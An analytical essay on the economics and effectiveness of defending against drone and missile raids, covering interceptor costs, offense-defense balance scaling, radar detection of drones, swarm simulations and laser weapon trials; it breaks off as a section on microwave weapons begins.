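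Suppose a crew has ten Patriot interceptors, which cost $4 million each, and expects no resupply. Ten ballistic missiles will arrive later, each able to do $50 million of damage, and each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of stopping one. If the crew fires one interceptor at a drone, one missile will arrive unopposed, which adds $40 million to the expected damage, ten times the interceptor's price. If there is only a one in ten chance that the missiles will come, the added damage falls to $4 million, the same as the price. The cost of firing therefore depends on a forecast of the rest of the war, and the interceptor's price alone doesn't measure it.

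American commanders had reason to value each Patriot interceptor highly in the summer of 2026, when Cancian and Park estimated that the Iran war had used up about 65 percent of the country's stock. Army Times' *Iran war depleted US Patriot missile stockpiles, creating readiness challenges* (2026) reports their warning that the shortage could force commanders to save interceptors for the most valuable targets. Cancian said that new money would produce no missiles for three or four years.

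Few American shots seem to fit the best-known cost ratio, which compares a Patriot missile with a Shahed. Cancian and Park report in *Last Rounds?* that the United States rarely fired Patriots or Standard Missile-6s at cheap drones, although Gulf states may have done so early in the war. American and Gulf forces mostly used guns on helicopters and aircraft, along with air-to-air missiles. Some of those missiles cost $1 million each. Cancian and Park consider firing them better than letting the drone through, but not a long-term solution.

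Firing a missile can cost less than buying it did. Cancian and Park assume that missiles last 20 years in storage. If a defender has more old missiles than it could use before they expire, firing one costs almost nothing, even if the missile cost $1 million to buy.

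## Whether growth on both sides favors attack or defense

A cost-exchange ratio compares what two sides spend on one engagement. The offense-defense balance, a concept from international relations, compares the total an attacker must spend to win with the total the defender has spent. Garfinkel and Dafoe's *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019) quotes an example from the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones, in which a state must invest $3 million to defeat one that invests $1 million in its defense, so the balance is 3:1. Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (1998) similarly compares the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the forces the defender has deployed.

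Robert Jervis argued in an influential 1978 article that when attack is easier than defense, states fear one another more and have more reason to strike early. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* disputes the idea that a greater offensive advantage always makes things worse. In its mathematical model, two states do best when defense has a large advantage and worst when offense has a moderate one. With a moderate offensive advantage, they pay for heavy arms to deter attacks and still fight large wars. If offense has a very large advantage, wars are likely but shorter and cheaper.

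### Two armies that grow together

Lynn-Jones's definition implies that if $3 million is just enough to beat $1 million, $6 million is just enough to beat $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe reject this assumption. They write the attacker's expected success as a function F(A, D), where A is what the attacker invests and D is what the defender invests, in dollars or in weapons. Success can mean territory taken, hits on a ship or the chance of victory. They then define two measures:

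ratio-for-success = D / (the smallest A for which F(A, D) = S*)

success-from-a-ratio = F(D/R*, D)

Ratio-for-success is the defender's investment divided by the smallest investment with which the attacker can reach a chosen level of success, S*. A higher ratio means an easier attack. Lynn-Jones's 3:1 is the attacker's investment over the defender's, so it becomes one-third here. Success-from-a-ratio is the attacker's expected success when the defender invests R* times as much as the attacker. Either measure can change as both sides invest more.

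Their main example is an invasion across a border with ten possible crossing points. Each point has a limit on how many soldiers can usefully crowd into it, and the attacker loses two soldiers for each defender it meets. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its soldiers evenly. The attacker fills as many points as it can. The table applies their model with a limit of 1,000 soldiers per point.

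| Defenders | Soldiers who break through if the attacker has equal numbers | Attackers needed for 1,000 to break through | Ratio-for-success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 1,200 | 0.42 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 1,400 | 0.71 |
| 2,000 | 1,200 | 1,800 | 1.11 |
| 3,000 | 1,200 | 2,800 | 1.07 |
| 4,000 | 800 | 5,000 | 0.80 |
| 5,000 | 0 | impossible | 0 |

If each side has 1,000 soldiers and the defender spreads them evenly across ten points, each point has 100 defenders. The attacker can send all 1,000 soldiers to one point, lose 200 and get 800 through. If each side has 5,000, each point has 500 defenders, enough to destroy the largest force that can fit there. In this example, growth on both sides first helps the attacker exploit gaps and then helps the defender close them, a pattern Garfinkel and Dafoe call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

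They find the same pattern in the search for software flaws. If a program has ten flaws and the attacker and defender each find five at random, the attacker has, on average, 2.5 that the defender missed. If each side finds all ten, the attacker has none that the defender missed. They also suggest that France might have resisted Germany better in 1940 if both countries had spent twice as much, because France could then have extended its Maginot Line of fortifications along the Belgian border. That is plausible but can't be tested.

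### Whether the pattern holds in the air

Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together guarantee this pattern. A defender who fully covers a point must be able to stop nearly every attack there. A defender who invests enough must be able to fully cover every point. At some lower level of investment, the defender must leave gaps that the attacker can exploit. An attack that fails at every point must fail overall. Garfinkel and Dafoe call full coverage of every point "defensive saturation," which is almost the opposite of a raid saturating a defense.

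For missiles fired at a warship, they treat each path to the ship as a point. They use a standard formula in which A missiles face D interceptors, spread evenly:

expected hits = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

Suppose an interceptor destroys its target with probability P = 0.7, a surviving missile hits the ship with probability Q = 1, and the ship fires two interceptors at each missile. On average, 0.9 missiles hit when ten face 20 interceptors, and nine hit when 100 face 200. Growth on both sides keeps helping the attacker unless the defender can fill every path with interceptors. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that it can, because the interceptors would get in one another's way and a ship can carry only so many. Extra interceptors also do nothing against a missile that the defense fails to track, as in Wilkening's model.

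This result depends on counting hits rather than the share of missiles that get through, which is 9 percent in both cases. The increase from 0.9 hits to nine could be fatal for a single ship, but if the number of defended ships also grew tenfold, each would be as safe as before.

Garfinkel and Dafoe consider a drone swarm attacking a target that another swarm defends. They think full coverage is more likely here than with missiles, because defending drones could coordinate, hover in place and destroy several attackers in turn. They conclude that it is "plausible but far from certain" that growth on both sides would favor attack at first and defense later.

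Whether a fully covered point is safe depends on the interceptor. An interceptor drone that rams its target destroys at most one attacker, as a missile does, so the missile formula applies and hits keep growing as numbers increase. A ramming drone may be able to turn around after a miss and try again, which would raise P, but hits would still grow. The defender gains much more from a drone that can destroy several attackers and survive.

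The defender can cover every point only if there is also a limit on how many attackers can reach one point. Suppose the defender divides its interceptor drones equally among ten towns, the interceptors cannot move between towns, and each destroys exactly one attacker. If each side has 100 drones and the attacker sends all of them to one town, 90 get through. If each side has 1,000, 900 get through, and the number keeps rising as both forces grow. But if only 200 attackers can reach a town in one raid, 2,000 interceptors are enough to protect every town.

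The airspace over a town can hold far more drones than a border crossing can hold soldiers, and an attacker can send them in waves. The point at which growth on both sides starts to favor the defender could therefore lie beyond what any country can build. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model has only one round of fighting. They expect that more rounds would not usually change the pattern, but they had not studied this in depth.

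The reach of the interceptors matters as well as their number. If every interceptor in the example could reach any town in time, 100 of them would stop all 100 attackers. But interceptors with longer reach would be more expensive, and the defender would have to detect the attack early enough for them to get there.

The other two conditions are easier to judge. One is that defenses have gaps at low investment, which is certainly true because no country can defend everything it values. The other is that an attack that fails everywhere has failed overall. That depends on its purpose, since one that hits nothing may still use up scarce interceptors.

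Garfinkel and Dafoe expect growth in swarms to help attackers at first. Their argument for a later shift toward the defender assumes that drones do most of the defending, and they say it is weaker if guns or weapons that affect a wide area play a larger part. They also assume that the two sides' investments stay in proportion. If one side can afford to grow faster than the other, the result can change regardless of scaling.

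### Whether drones are hard to stop

The scaling model keeps the technology fixed and changes only the numbers. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) call this quantitative change in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*. An example is the competition between Britain and Germany to build more dreadnought battleships before the First World War. The invention of the dreadnought was a qualitative change. They consider qualitative changes harder to predict, because armed forces find the right tactics for a new weapon partly by trial and error.

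In *Will the Drone Always Get Through?*, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) ask whether drones are a qualitative change that favors attack. They use research on radar engineering and air defense to judge whether drones can get past a modern integrated defense, a network of radars, missiles, guns and fighter aircraft. They study only armed drones with a maximum takeoff weight above 600 kilograms, such as the Turkish Bayraktar TB2 and the American Reaper, which fire missiles and return to base.

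Radar can detect drones, despite the common claim that they are too small to see. The TB2's wingspan is 12 meters, compared with 9.5 meters for an F-16 fighter, and shape often affects the strength of a radar echo more than size does. Three 15-centimeter squares that meet at a corner can return as strong an echo as a sphere more than five meters across. An object's radar cross section describes the strength of its echo. Halving the cross section cuts detection range by only 15 percent, and reducing it by 99 percent cuts the range by about two-thirds. Calcara and colleagues report that Russian early warning radars can detect an aircraft with a cross section of 10 square meters at up to 350 kilometers, and one with a cross section of 0.1 square meters at up to 120 kilometers.

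Flying low helps a drone avoid radar. A ground radar can detect an aircraft at an altitude of 10 kilometers from more than 400 kilometers away, but one at 200 meters from only about 80 kilometers, because the Earth's curvature hides it. Bombers and cruise missiles have flown low for this reason for decades. Defenders can recover some of the lost range by putting radars on masts, hills, balloons or aircraft. Flying low also brings a drone within reach of guns and shoulder-fired missiles.

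Slow flight can help drones avoid detection because radar software discards slow-moving echoes, which often come from birds or road traffic. Defenders can change those filters, and modern radars have enough computing power to follow hundreds of objects at once. Slow drones are also easier targets for guns and fighter aircraft.

Calcara and colleagues argue that forecasts often assume drones will improve while defenses stay the same. Stealth shaping, for example, deflects radar waves away from the transmitter, but a radar network with receivers in several places can pick up some of the deflected waves. Stealth is also expensive, so adding it would take away one of drones' main advantages, their low price. Calcara and colleagues caution against assuming that defenses will lose, though they do not predict that defenses will win.

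Their case against saturation is weaker. They point out that jamming uses no ammunition and that gun systems can fire at many targets. One of their examples is the Russian Pantsir, whose gun can fire 750 rounds before reloading, or 18 seconds of continuous fire at 2,500 rounds per minute. They rightly say that what matters is how many rounds it takes to destroy a drone, but they do not give that number.

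Calcara and colleagues also cite recent wars. In Libya in 2019, one faction used Chinese-made drones almost freely until Turkey sent the other side air defenses that quickly shot them down. In Ukraine, Russia destroyed eight or nine of about 20 TB2s in the first part of the 2022 invasion. Azerbaijan's TB2s did well against Armenia in 2020, but they attribute this to outdated Armenian defenses and Turkish jamming. The cases fit their argument, but almost no case could contradict it if analysts decide only after a drone succeeds that the defense was not modern enough.

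### What survives for small, cheap drones

The 600-kilogram minimum excludes most of the drones in the debate over cheap swarms. Calcara and colleagues leave out the smallest drones because short range and light payloads limit them to tactical effects. That reason does not apply to a Shahed, which weighs about 200 kilograms but can strike cities hundreds of kilometers away.

Much of the argument about radar still holds. Calcara and colleagues report that surveillance radars can track an object as small as a bird at 30 to 50 kilometers, and weapon-aiming radars can at 15 to 30. If a small drone has a similar echo and flies three kilometers a minute, crews have five to ten minutes to fire at it. But a radar that detects targets at 40 kilometers instead of 200 covers one twenty-fifth of the area, so a country needs many more radars to detect small drones everywhere. A defense that can track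 small drones within radar range may therefore have large gaps in its coverage.

The evidence about TB2 losses does not apply to one-way attack drones. Ukraine needed its TB2s to come back, so losing nearly half of them was a serious defeat. If a defense stopped the same share of one-way attack drones, more than half would still get through.

Calcara and colleagues note that a cheap drone must trade range against payload, so armor or concrete around critical sites, along with nearby guns, might prevent serious damage. This could protect a radar or a command post, but a country cannot harden every apartment building and power line. Calcara and colleagues did not study drones used as decoys.

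### One balance or many

Critics said that scholars had no agreed definition of the offense-defense balance and no way to measure it. Glaser and Kaufmann responded by defining the balance in terms of a particular objective, taking territory. Calcara and colleagues think this literature has focused too much on land warfare. They avoid spending ratios because they are hard to measure, and instead examine how well an aircraft can penetrate defended airspace.

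An essay on the blog The Course Correct argues that the balance between attack and defense varies with the objective, the two countries and which of them attacks. In one of its examples, a country must spend three dollars on attack for every dollar its mountainous neighbor spends on defense, but six dollars on defense for every dollar the neighbor spends on attack. Relative to the neighbor's spending, attack is half as expensive as defense for the country, even though its attack is at a disadvantage. If the country strengthened its defenses until the neighbor had to spend a dollar on attack for every dollar the country spent on defense, defense would be the better choice for both.

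Garfinkel and Dafoe agree that it is often better to speak of "an" offense-defense balance than "the" balance, and they define each balance for a given objective, form of conflict and set of actors. The balance for hitting power stations with drones can therefore differ from the balance for using them to sink ships or capture villages. Cheap drones could make it easier to bomb a city but harder to take ground, because they also kill advancing soldiers.

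Even with a fixed objective, the balance is hard to measure. An analyst would need results at many levels of investment on both sides, but a war shows only the levels the two sides chose, and their weapons change as they fight. The defender's spending on drone defense is also hard to isolate. A Patriot battery protects against ballistic missiles as well as drones, so charging its whole cost to drone defense makes attacking with drones look easier than it is.

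## Computer simulations of swarms against defenders

Researchers can simulate the same battle thousands of times with 20 defenders, then with 21, then with 22, which is impossible in a real war. Most of these simulations are agent-based, meaning that the researcher writes rules for a single drone, such as how it steers and how likely it is to hit an enemy at a given distance. The program then moves every drone a small step at a time and uses random numbers to decide which ones are lost. The researcher doesn't have to assume in advance that losses follow one of Lanchester's laws.

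### An early simulation of drones against drones

*Agent-Based Simulation and Analysis of a Defensive UAV Swarm* (Munoz, 2011) simulates a ship that launches small explosive drones at a swarm of one-way attack drones modeled on the Harop, an Israeli drone that hunts for radars. Munoz first tried Lanchester's equations, but they did not show which features of the defense mattered. In the simulation, the ship sends one or more defending drones at each attacker it detects. A defender flies to its target and explodes beside it, which destroys the attacker 85 percent of the time.

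Munoz varied eleven factors and measured the share of attackers destroyed. Five factors mattered most: the speed and endurance of the defending drones, the number launched at each attacker, the attackers' approach speed, and the number of hits the ship could survive. The last factor mattered partly because a run ended when the attackers disabled the ship, so a tougher ship had more time to shoot down drones.

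The number of attackers was not on the final list, probably because Munoz assumed that the ship could immediately send a defender at every attacker it detected. With no limit on how many attackers the ship could engage at once, the simulation could not show saturation.

### Guns and interceptors along a line

Randow and colleagues use a simpler geometry, a single line, which makes the effect of weapon range easier to see. They treat each force as a density that moves along the line, like traffic on a road. The attackers fly toward a target at constant speed. A fixed defense, such as a group of guns, destroys drones within its range, and does so faster the closer they are. A mobile defense of interceptor drones flies out to meet the attackers, then turns and chases them at up to the same speed. The unit of distance is σ, the standard deviation of the attackers' positions, so about two-thirds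 of the swarm flies within one σ of its center.

Randow and colleagues first assume that interceptors survive every attack, and give the fixed guns and mobile interceptors the same firepower and a range of 3σ. About 55 percent of the attackers get past the guns alone, 10 percent past the interceptors alone and 5.7 percent past both. The interceptors stop more attackers because they keep the swarm within range for longer, while the guns can fire only as it passes.

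The result for both defenses together is close to 0.55 × 0.10, which the leakage formula gives for independent layers. The guns follow Lanchester's area-fire equation, so they stop the same share of a raid of any size. The model therefore leaves out saturation, a serious omission when simulating drone swarms.

The simulations then keep total firepower constant and divide it between interceptors and guns. If interceptors supply 80 percent of it, the guns need a range of only about 1σ for attacker losses to reach 95 percent. Guns alone need a range of about 7σ.

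The spread of the guns along the line hardly matters as long as the attackers have to pass all of them, because a scattered group fires less intensely than a tight cluster but for longer. Spread does matter for interceptors with a range of only 1σ, which do worst in a tight group and best when they spread out three times as far. Much of this comes from the steering rule, which makes an interceptor group's speed proportional to its distance from the attackers. To keep pace, the group has to trail about 2.5σ behind them, where a tight group with such short range can reach almost nothing. Interceptors that closed the gap would have less need to spread out.

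Randow and colleagues use α for the number of interceptors lost per attacker destroyed by interceptors. It is 0 if interceptors survive and 1 if each rams one attacker. In a case where α is 1, the two swarms are equal in size and range is unlimited, a defender without guns uses up every interceptor to destroy all the attackers. If guns supply half of the firepower, about 57 percent of the interceptors are left.

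The defender also has to decide when single-use interceptors should attack. Attacking early gives them longer to chase the swarm but uses them up against attackers at full strength. Waiting until the guns have thinned the swarm lets more of them survive but leaves them less time. Neither choice is always better in the model. Atkinson and Kress's advice to hold scarce interceptors until jamming has taken effect doesn't account for the time an interceptor needs to catch its target.

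On a line, the attackers also cannot go around the defenses, approach from several sides or fly behind a hill. Randow and colleagues present their results as illustrations of how the equations behave.

### Ghost herding

If attackers avoid defenders, the defense can herd them off course as well as shoot them down. In *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control*, Walton and colleagues simulate attackers that head for a valuable target while keeping some distance from one another and steering away from nearby defenders. Both sides shoot, and shots are more effective at short range. In one example, 25 defenders with better weapons face 100 attackers. If the defenders stay where they are, some attackers get through and destroy the target. The target is more likely to survive if the defenders follow flight paths that a program has optimized to protect it.

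The program cannot follow every possible sequence of random losses while it searches. Walton and colleagues therefore give each drone a probability of having survived so far, which falls as enemies fire at it, and compare three ways of using that probability.

In the first model, a drone that has probably been destroyed does less damage but repels attackers as strongly as before. The program exploits this by putting defenders in the attackers' way. The attackers shoot them down and then keep swerving as if the drones were still there, an effect that Walton and colleagues call ghost herding. In the second model, a drone's influence is proportional to its chance of having survived. The third removes a drone completely once that chance falls to 50 percent.

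In the test with 2,066 attackers, the first model greatly overstated the target's chance of survival because of ghost herding, a physically impossible effect.

It also distorts the number of defenders needed to protect the target from 50 attackers, which Walton and colleagues call the critical defender count. The table shows the counts they found by testing one to 70 defenders.

| Whose weapons reach 10 percent farther | Model with ghost herding | Influence falls with survival | Influence ends at 50 percent |
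|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 21 | 52 | 65 |
| Defenders | 21 | 37 | 30 |

The same battle requires 21 defenders in the first model but 52 or 65 in the other two. The first model's number stays the same whichever side has the longer reach, because its defenders protect the target mostly by blocking the attackers' path.

The two corrected models still differ by 13 defenders in the first case (52 versus 65), and the model with the higher estimate there has the lower one in the second case. Walton and colleagues checked both models against random simulations at four force sizes, one too small and one large enough in each case. Both correctly predicted whether the target survived and roughly when it was lost, but four checks are not enough to show whether 52 or 65 is closer to the right number.

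### What a longer range is worth

Clark, Mudrik and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*, tried to replace such searches with a formula. In their battle, the attackers also fly toward a target and steer around defenders, while the defenders fly straight at the center of the attacking swarm. Every drone fires at its nearest enemy. Clark and colleagues varied the size of each swarm, its rate of fire and its weapon range. They found that the share of attackers surviving depends mainly on the number of defenders divided by an "effective" number of attackers:

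effective attackers = 5 × e^(−1.8 × Rd/Ra) × N × (λa/λd)^0.6

Here N is the actual number of attackers, Ra and Rd are the ranges of the attackers' and defenders' weapons, and λa and λd are their rates of fire. The defenders win when their number is about twice the effective number of attackers. This is a rough rule, since at least a fifth of the attackers survive at that point on the smooth curve Clark and colleagues fitted to their results.

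If both sides have identical weapons, the formula calls for about 1.65 defenders per attacker. The attackers have the advantage because they spread out and fly around the defenders, who then have to chase them. In one run with 40 identical drones on each side, the attackers destroyed all the defenders and the target.

Under Lanchester's square law, the number of defenders needed would vary with the ratio of firing rates to the power 0.5, and under his linear law to the power 1. The simulated exponent of 0.6 is closer to the square law, as one would expect when both sides aim and the survivors keep firing. With this exponent, doubling the defenders' rate of fire cuts the number needed by about a third.

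Clark and colleagues show how a buyer could use the formula to choose between two defending drones. Suppose 50 attackers have a rate of fire of 1 and a range of 6, in arbitrary units. The first drone fires twice as fast as the attackers but has a range of only 4. The second matches the attackers in both. The formula gives a requirement of about 99 of the first drone or 83 of the second, so the second is the better buy if it costs less than about 1.2 times the price of the first.

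The formula works only when the defenders' range is more than about 0.6 times the attackers', and the first drone, at 0.67, is close to that limit. When the defenders' range falls below a short critical value, the effective number of attackers rises by a factor of 10 to 100, whatever the attackers' range. This is probably because attackers begin to steer away when a defender is six units off, so a defender with a much shorter range rarely gets a good shot. Clark and colleagues did not vary that distance, so they could not test this explanation. An attack drone that keeps to its programmed route would not swerve, so the same threshold might not exist.

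For Walton and colleagues' 50 attackers, the formula gives about 97 defenders when the attackers have the 10 percent advantage in range and 69 when the defenders have it. This 29 percent drop matches the drop from 52 to 37 in the model where influence falls with survival, but the formula's numbers are almost twice as high. Some of the gap probably comes from the flight paths, since Walton and colleagues optimized theirs. The third model's drop from 65 to 30 is much larger, so range matters in all the simulations, but the size of its effect varies.

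### Dividing up the targets

Allen tested coordination more directly, using interceptor drones that are lost when they destroy an attacker. Each trial had 8 to 12 attackers and 10 to 16 interceptors, with at least one interceptor for every attacker. The interceptors flew about 1.5 times as fast as the attackers. The attackers flew toward several valuable targets and made sudden turns at times set before the battle.

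In the simplest tactic, each interceptor chased the nearest attacker. This stopped 80.2 percent of the attackers on average but stopped all of them in only 14.6 percent of trials. These figures are compatible because, under Wilkening's formula, a defense with an 80 percent chance of stopping each of ten attackers stops all ten only about 11 percent of the time.

In Allen's simulations, a central planner that tried to send an interceptor at every attacker succeeded 94.6 percent of the time against attackers that dodged, and game-theoretic tactics raised that to 96.8 percent. Dividing up the targets added 80 percentage points, and anticipating the attackers added about two, or roughly 11 successes in 500 trials. Against attackers that did not dodge, the central planner succeeded 95.8 percent of the time and the game-theoretic tactics 96.6 percent. Allen puts the chance that the game-theoretic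 tactics are really better at 99.9 percent against dodging attackers and 86 percent against those that did not dodge.

These success rates assume a coordinator that always knows where every drone is and can always reach every interceptor. The simulation also ignores altitude and counts some near misses as hits. An interceptor approaching from behind at a similar speed can score a hit from up to about 100 meters away, although the physical collision distance is about three meters. Allen left out attackers faster than the interceptors because the simulation could not represent such high-speed collisions realistically. The results therefore do not apply to jet-powered drones that outrun their interceptors.

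Clark and colleagues also studied coordination among drones that can be lost during a mission. They used the example of a group of underwater vehicles that each search one section of an area. Without communication, a lost vehicle's findings are lost with it. If neighbors share their findings when they pass each other, the survivors can change their routes to cover the gap. To search 20 percent of the area, a group that does not communicate needs an effective size about three times as large as one that does, and to search 80 percent it needs to be about ten times as large. The simulation assumes that the whole group learns of a loss instantly, which favors the communicating group. The example does not involve air defense, but it shows why it could matter whether drones in an attacking swarm can take over from lost ones.

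In a third scenario, defenders chase attackers that scatter in different directions. A shared algorithm assigns the attacker that has gone farthest to the nearest defender, then assigns the rest in order. Under this algorithm, eight times as many attackers require about four times as many defenders. When Clark and colleagues used a program to plan the defenders' paths, eight times as many attackers seemed to require only twice as many defenders, a result they call preliminary. The comparison also favors the planned paths, because that program minimized the distance flown and did not limit the time, while the first method was designed to catch every attacker as quickly as possible.

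Defenders here can keep up with a swarm whose numbers grow faster than their own because each defender destroys any attacker that comes within range and then goes after the next. Interceptors that are destroyed along with their targets cannot do this, so their number has to grow at least as fast as the swarm.

Patrol patterns also matter when defenders must first find the attackers. In *Defensive Swarm*, another Naval Postgraduate School thesis, Padgett (2017) ran 78,580 simulations of drones guarding a remote base. Drones that patrolled assigned sectors, with armed drones already in the air, stopped about 80 percent of attackers, compared with 45 percent for drones that searched at random. The sector patrols stopped only 44 percent if the armed drones waited on the ground until another drone found an enemy. Swarms of fewer than 140 drones rarely stopped half of the attackers, while swarms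 of 220 stopped at least 90 percent if 40 percent or more of the drones were armed. These thresholds are weak evidence about air defense because most of the attackers were snipers and mortar teams.

### Which battles the simulations describe

The simulations give different results partly because they model different kinds of battle. The table covers simulations of drones fighting drones, and from Clark and colleagues it includes only the swarm battle.

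| Simulation | Attackers shoot at defenders | Attackers steer around defenders | A kill uses up a defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munoz | No | No | Yes |
| Randow and colleagues | No | No | Depends on α |
| Walton and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Clark and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Allen | No | No | Yes |

The critical defender counts and critical weapon range come from simulations in which the attackers shoot at interceptor drones and steer around them. These results apply to armed drones fighting each other. They do not show how many interceptors a city needs against a mass raid, because a Geran on a programmed route does neither. Munoz and Allen simulated something closer to a mass raid, but Munoz gave the ship unlimited capacity to respond and Allen never tested more than 12 attackers. None of the five simulates a raid of several hundred one-way drones against a defense that can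 run out of time or ammunition.

None of the simulations is calibrated to combat data. Munoz took the 85 percent kill probability from published literature, and Padgett based the drones' speed on a commercial quadcopter. Randow and colleagues leave calibration to later work. Walton and colleagues tested their shortcuts against random simulations that use the same rules for movement and shooting. This shows that the shortcuts are sound, but it doesn't test whether the rules are realistic. Walton and colleagues also say that their defender counts are not force requirements for any real battle. Clark and colleagues don't claim that their exponents hold outside their models.

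Some of the missing numbers would be fairly easy to get from a war. Crews who record how many interceptor drones they launch and how many targets they destroy can calculate α directly. Measuring how strongly attackers avoid defenders would be much harder, because it requires the tracks of both sides' drones.

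## Tests of lasers, microwaves, jamming, guns and low-cost missiles

Live trials can provide the kill probabilities that simulations have to assume, but most published trials have few targets, and often only the manufacturer reports the score. Even a perfect score in a small trial leaves a wide range of possible kill probabilities. A weapon that hits 82 percent of the time will hit 15 targets out of 15 in about one trial in twenty, so that score can't distinguish a weapon that misses 15 drones in a hundred from one that misses one in a hundred.

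### Lasers and the seconds each target takes

A high-energy laser holds its beam on one spot of a drone until the heat breaks the airframe or ruins the parts inside. The Congressional Budget Office's *Options to Counter Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (July 2026), which covers drones less than ten feet long, gives tens of seconds for this. Globes' *What happened to Iron Beam?* gives several seconds for Iron Beam, Israel's 100-kilowatt laser. The crew needs a clear line of sight, and cloud, rain, smoke and dust weaken the beam, according to Euromaidan Press' *Deputy commander-in-chief says Ukraine’s new laser can already kill FPVs* (2026).

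Reported laser ranges vary widely. The maker of Blysk, a Ukrainian laser, gives its range as one kilometer. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine reveals powerful Tryzub laser designed to shoot down Russian drones* (2026) reports 1.5 kilometers for another Ukrainian laser against reconnaissance drones. Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, reports that Iron Beam's designers aimed for up to ten kilometers.

Power and heat also limit lasers. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that a 50-kilowatt laser draws about 150 kilowatts. Yehoshua Kalisky, an Israeli researcher, told Globes that about 70 percent of the input turns into heat. At that rate, a 100-kilowatt beam produces roughly 230 kilowatts of heat, which the crew must remove while the laser fires. The War Zone's *Israel’s Iron Beam Laser Air Defense System Has Downed Enemy Drones* notes that a laser can fire only a limited number of shots in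 a row before it must stop to cool.

AeroVironment, the American maker of the LOCUST laser, claims that each shot costs less than $5, according to Inside Unmanned Systems. But a laser works on one target at a time, so the number of drones it can stop depends on how long they stay in range. If drones fly at 50 meters per second across a zone 5 kilometers long, the laser can reach each one for 100 seconds. If it needs five seconds to burn through a drone and two to turn to the next, it can stop 14 drones that arrive together, for about $70, and cheaper shots would not raise that number.

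The table varies the drone's speed, the zone and the time per target. A drone flying at 150 meters per second is nearly as fast as the jet-powered Geran-3, which CSIS's *Drone Saturation* lists at up to 550 to 600 kilometers an hour. A laser with a range of one kilometer covers at most two kilometers of a drone's path.

| Drone speed | Length of zone | Drones stopped at 7 seconds each | Drones stopped at 20 seconds each |
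|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m/s | 5 km | 14 | 5 |
| 150 m/s | 5 km | 4 | 1 |
| 50 m/s | 2 km | 5 | 2 |
| 150 m/s | 2 km | 1 | 0 |

The spacing between drones affects the result as much as speed does. At seven seconds per drone, the same laser could stop 50 drones arriving ten seconds apart, provided it did not overheat.

Kalisky expects more power to solve the problem, because a stronger beam burns through faster. Researchers in the United States are working toward 500 kilowatts. If five times the power cut the burn from five seconds to one, the laser would still need two seconds to turn to each target. In the 5-kilometer zone it would then stop 33 slow drones instead of 14, a little over twice as many, while producing five times the heat.

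The cost per kill should also include the laser's purchase price. Globes puts each Iron Beam at tens of millions of shekels and a belt of them along Israel's northern border at billions. The price of a hypothetical $10 million laser works out to $500,000 per kill if it destroys 20 drones in its service life, and $5,000 if it destroys 2,000. Lasers therefore cost least per kill where drones come often and by the same route.

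### What lasers have hit

Israel has the longest combat record with lasers. In May 2025 its military said that lasers had intercepted about 40 drones during the wider Gaza war, most of them Hezbollah's. Defense News (2025) reported that the defense ministry would not name the weapons and said that no Iron Beam components were used, but The Jerusalem Post credits "various forms of Iron Beam." Rafael, which makes Iron Beam, later released footage of one interception.

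Israel's Iron Beam laser worked against some 40 drones in 2024, and the first system reached the air force in December 2025. During the much larger war of 2026, the military said that it was not using the laser and that the system was not ready for regular use. Globes reported in March that crews in northern Israel were bringing down Hezbollah drones with helicopters and even assault rifles. By the summer, Israel had tested Iron Beam together with Iron Dome as a defense against large raids (Greenberg, 2026, *Israel tests Iron Dome with Iron Beam*). *Iron Beam delivered to IDF, but ‘game-changing’ laser shield remains offline* (Zomer, 2026) reported that the laser was still out of service in August.

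Ukraine's best evidence for laser defense is a single interception on video. On November 25, 2026, Beskrestnov announced that the Blysk laser had shot down a jet-powered Geran near a critical infrastructure site. *Laser shoots down Russian drone in world first, says Ukraine* (Cook, 2026) adds that the military had begun using the laser that month. *Ukrainian laser weapon achieves first confirmed kill against Russian jet-powered Geran* (Cazalet, 2026) identifies the target in the footage as almost certainly a Geran-4 and notes that earlier laser claims from Ukraine, Russia, Turkey and the United States came without video. The footage shows that the laser can destroy a fast Geran, but one success doesn't show how often it fails.

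In February 2024 the U.S. Army sent four Stryker armored vehicles with 50-kilowatt lasers overseas. According to The EurAsian Times, they shot down all 15 target drones during a three-day Army assessment that June. But *Directed Energy Maneuver-Short Range Air Defense (DE M-SHORAD)*, a report by the Pentagon's independent test office, DOT&E, found the data from those three days too limited to assess the laser's effectiveness. It also noted that the deployment had prevented the scientific testing the Army had planned. Media reports called the lasers' performance in the Middle East unsatisfactory.

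In June 2025 soldiers at Fort Sill, Oklahoma, fired the lasers at a drone swarm alongside conventional weapons. The U.S. Army's *US Army tests laser weapons* presents the exercise as a source of data for the next design. That same month, according to DOT&E, the Army disarmed the prototypes and put one in a museum.

The U.S. Navy has also tested its lasers on few targets. In October 2025 it borrowed an Army LOCUST laser and fired it from the deck of the carrier *George H.W. Bush*. Roaten's *US Navy tests containerised directed energy weapon* reports company executives' account that the laser hit all 17 targets and that naval officers made half the kills after about 30 minutes of training. The destroyer *Preble* carries a different laser, HELIOS. Its maker, Lockheed Martin, says it brought down four drones at sea, according to Kyiv Post's *US Navy Laser Weapon Takes Down Four Drones in HELIOS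 Test*. The Pentagon's test office independently confirmed a successful 2024 trial against a drone but warned that the department lacked facilities to test such lasers safely, according to the Australian defense site EX2.

Laser safety is a practical problem. In February 2026 American border officials fired a laser at a balloon they had mistaken for a cartel drone, and the incident closed the airspace around El Paso for hours (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon and FAA have successful counterdrone laser trial run*). Aviation officials joined a safety test in New Mexico in March (DefenseScoop, *Inside a 'first of its kind' counter-drone laser test*). In August, according to the Army's account, troops on the border used the same type of laser to stop three drones that they linked to cartels (Lopez 2026, *Army lasers blast drones, proving directed-energy weapons are future*). These drones were real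 targets, but they were not trying to saturate a defense.

### Microwaves

A high-power microwave weapon emits a pulse that induces currents in a drone's circuits and disables them. The pulse spreads over an area, so one shot can stop every drone inside it, and the crew doesn't need to keep the weapon aimed at a single spot, as with a laser.

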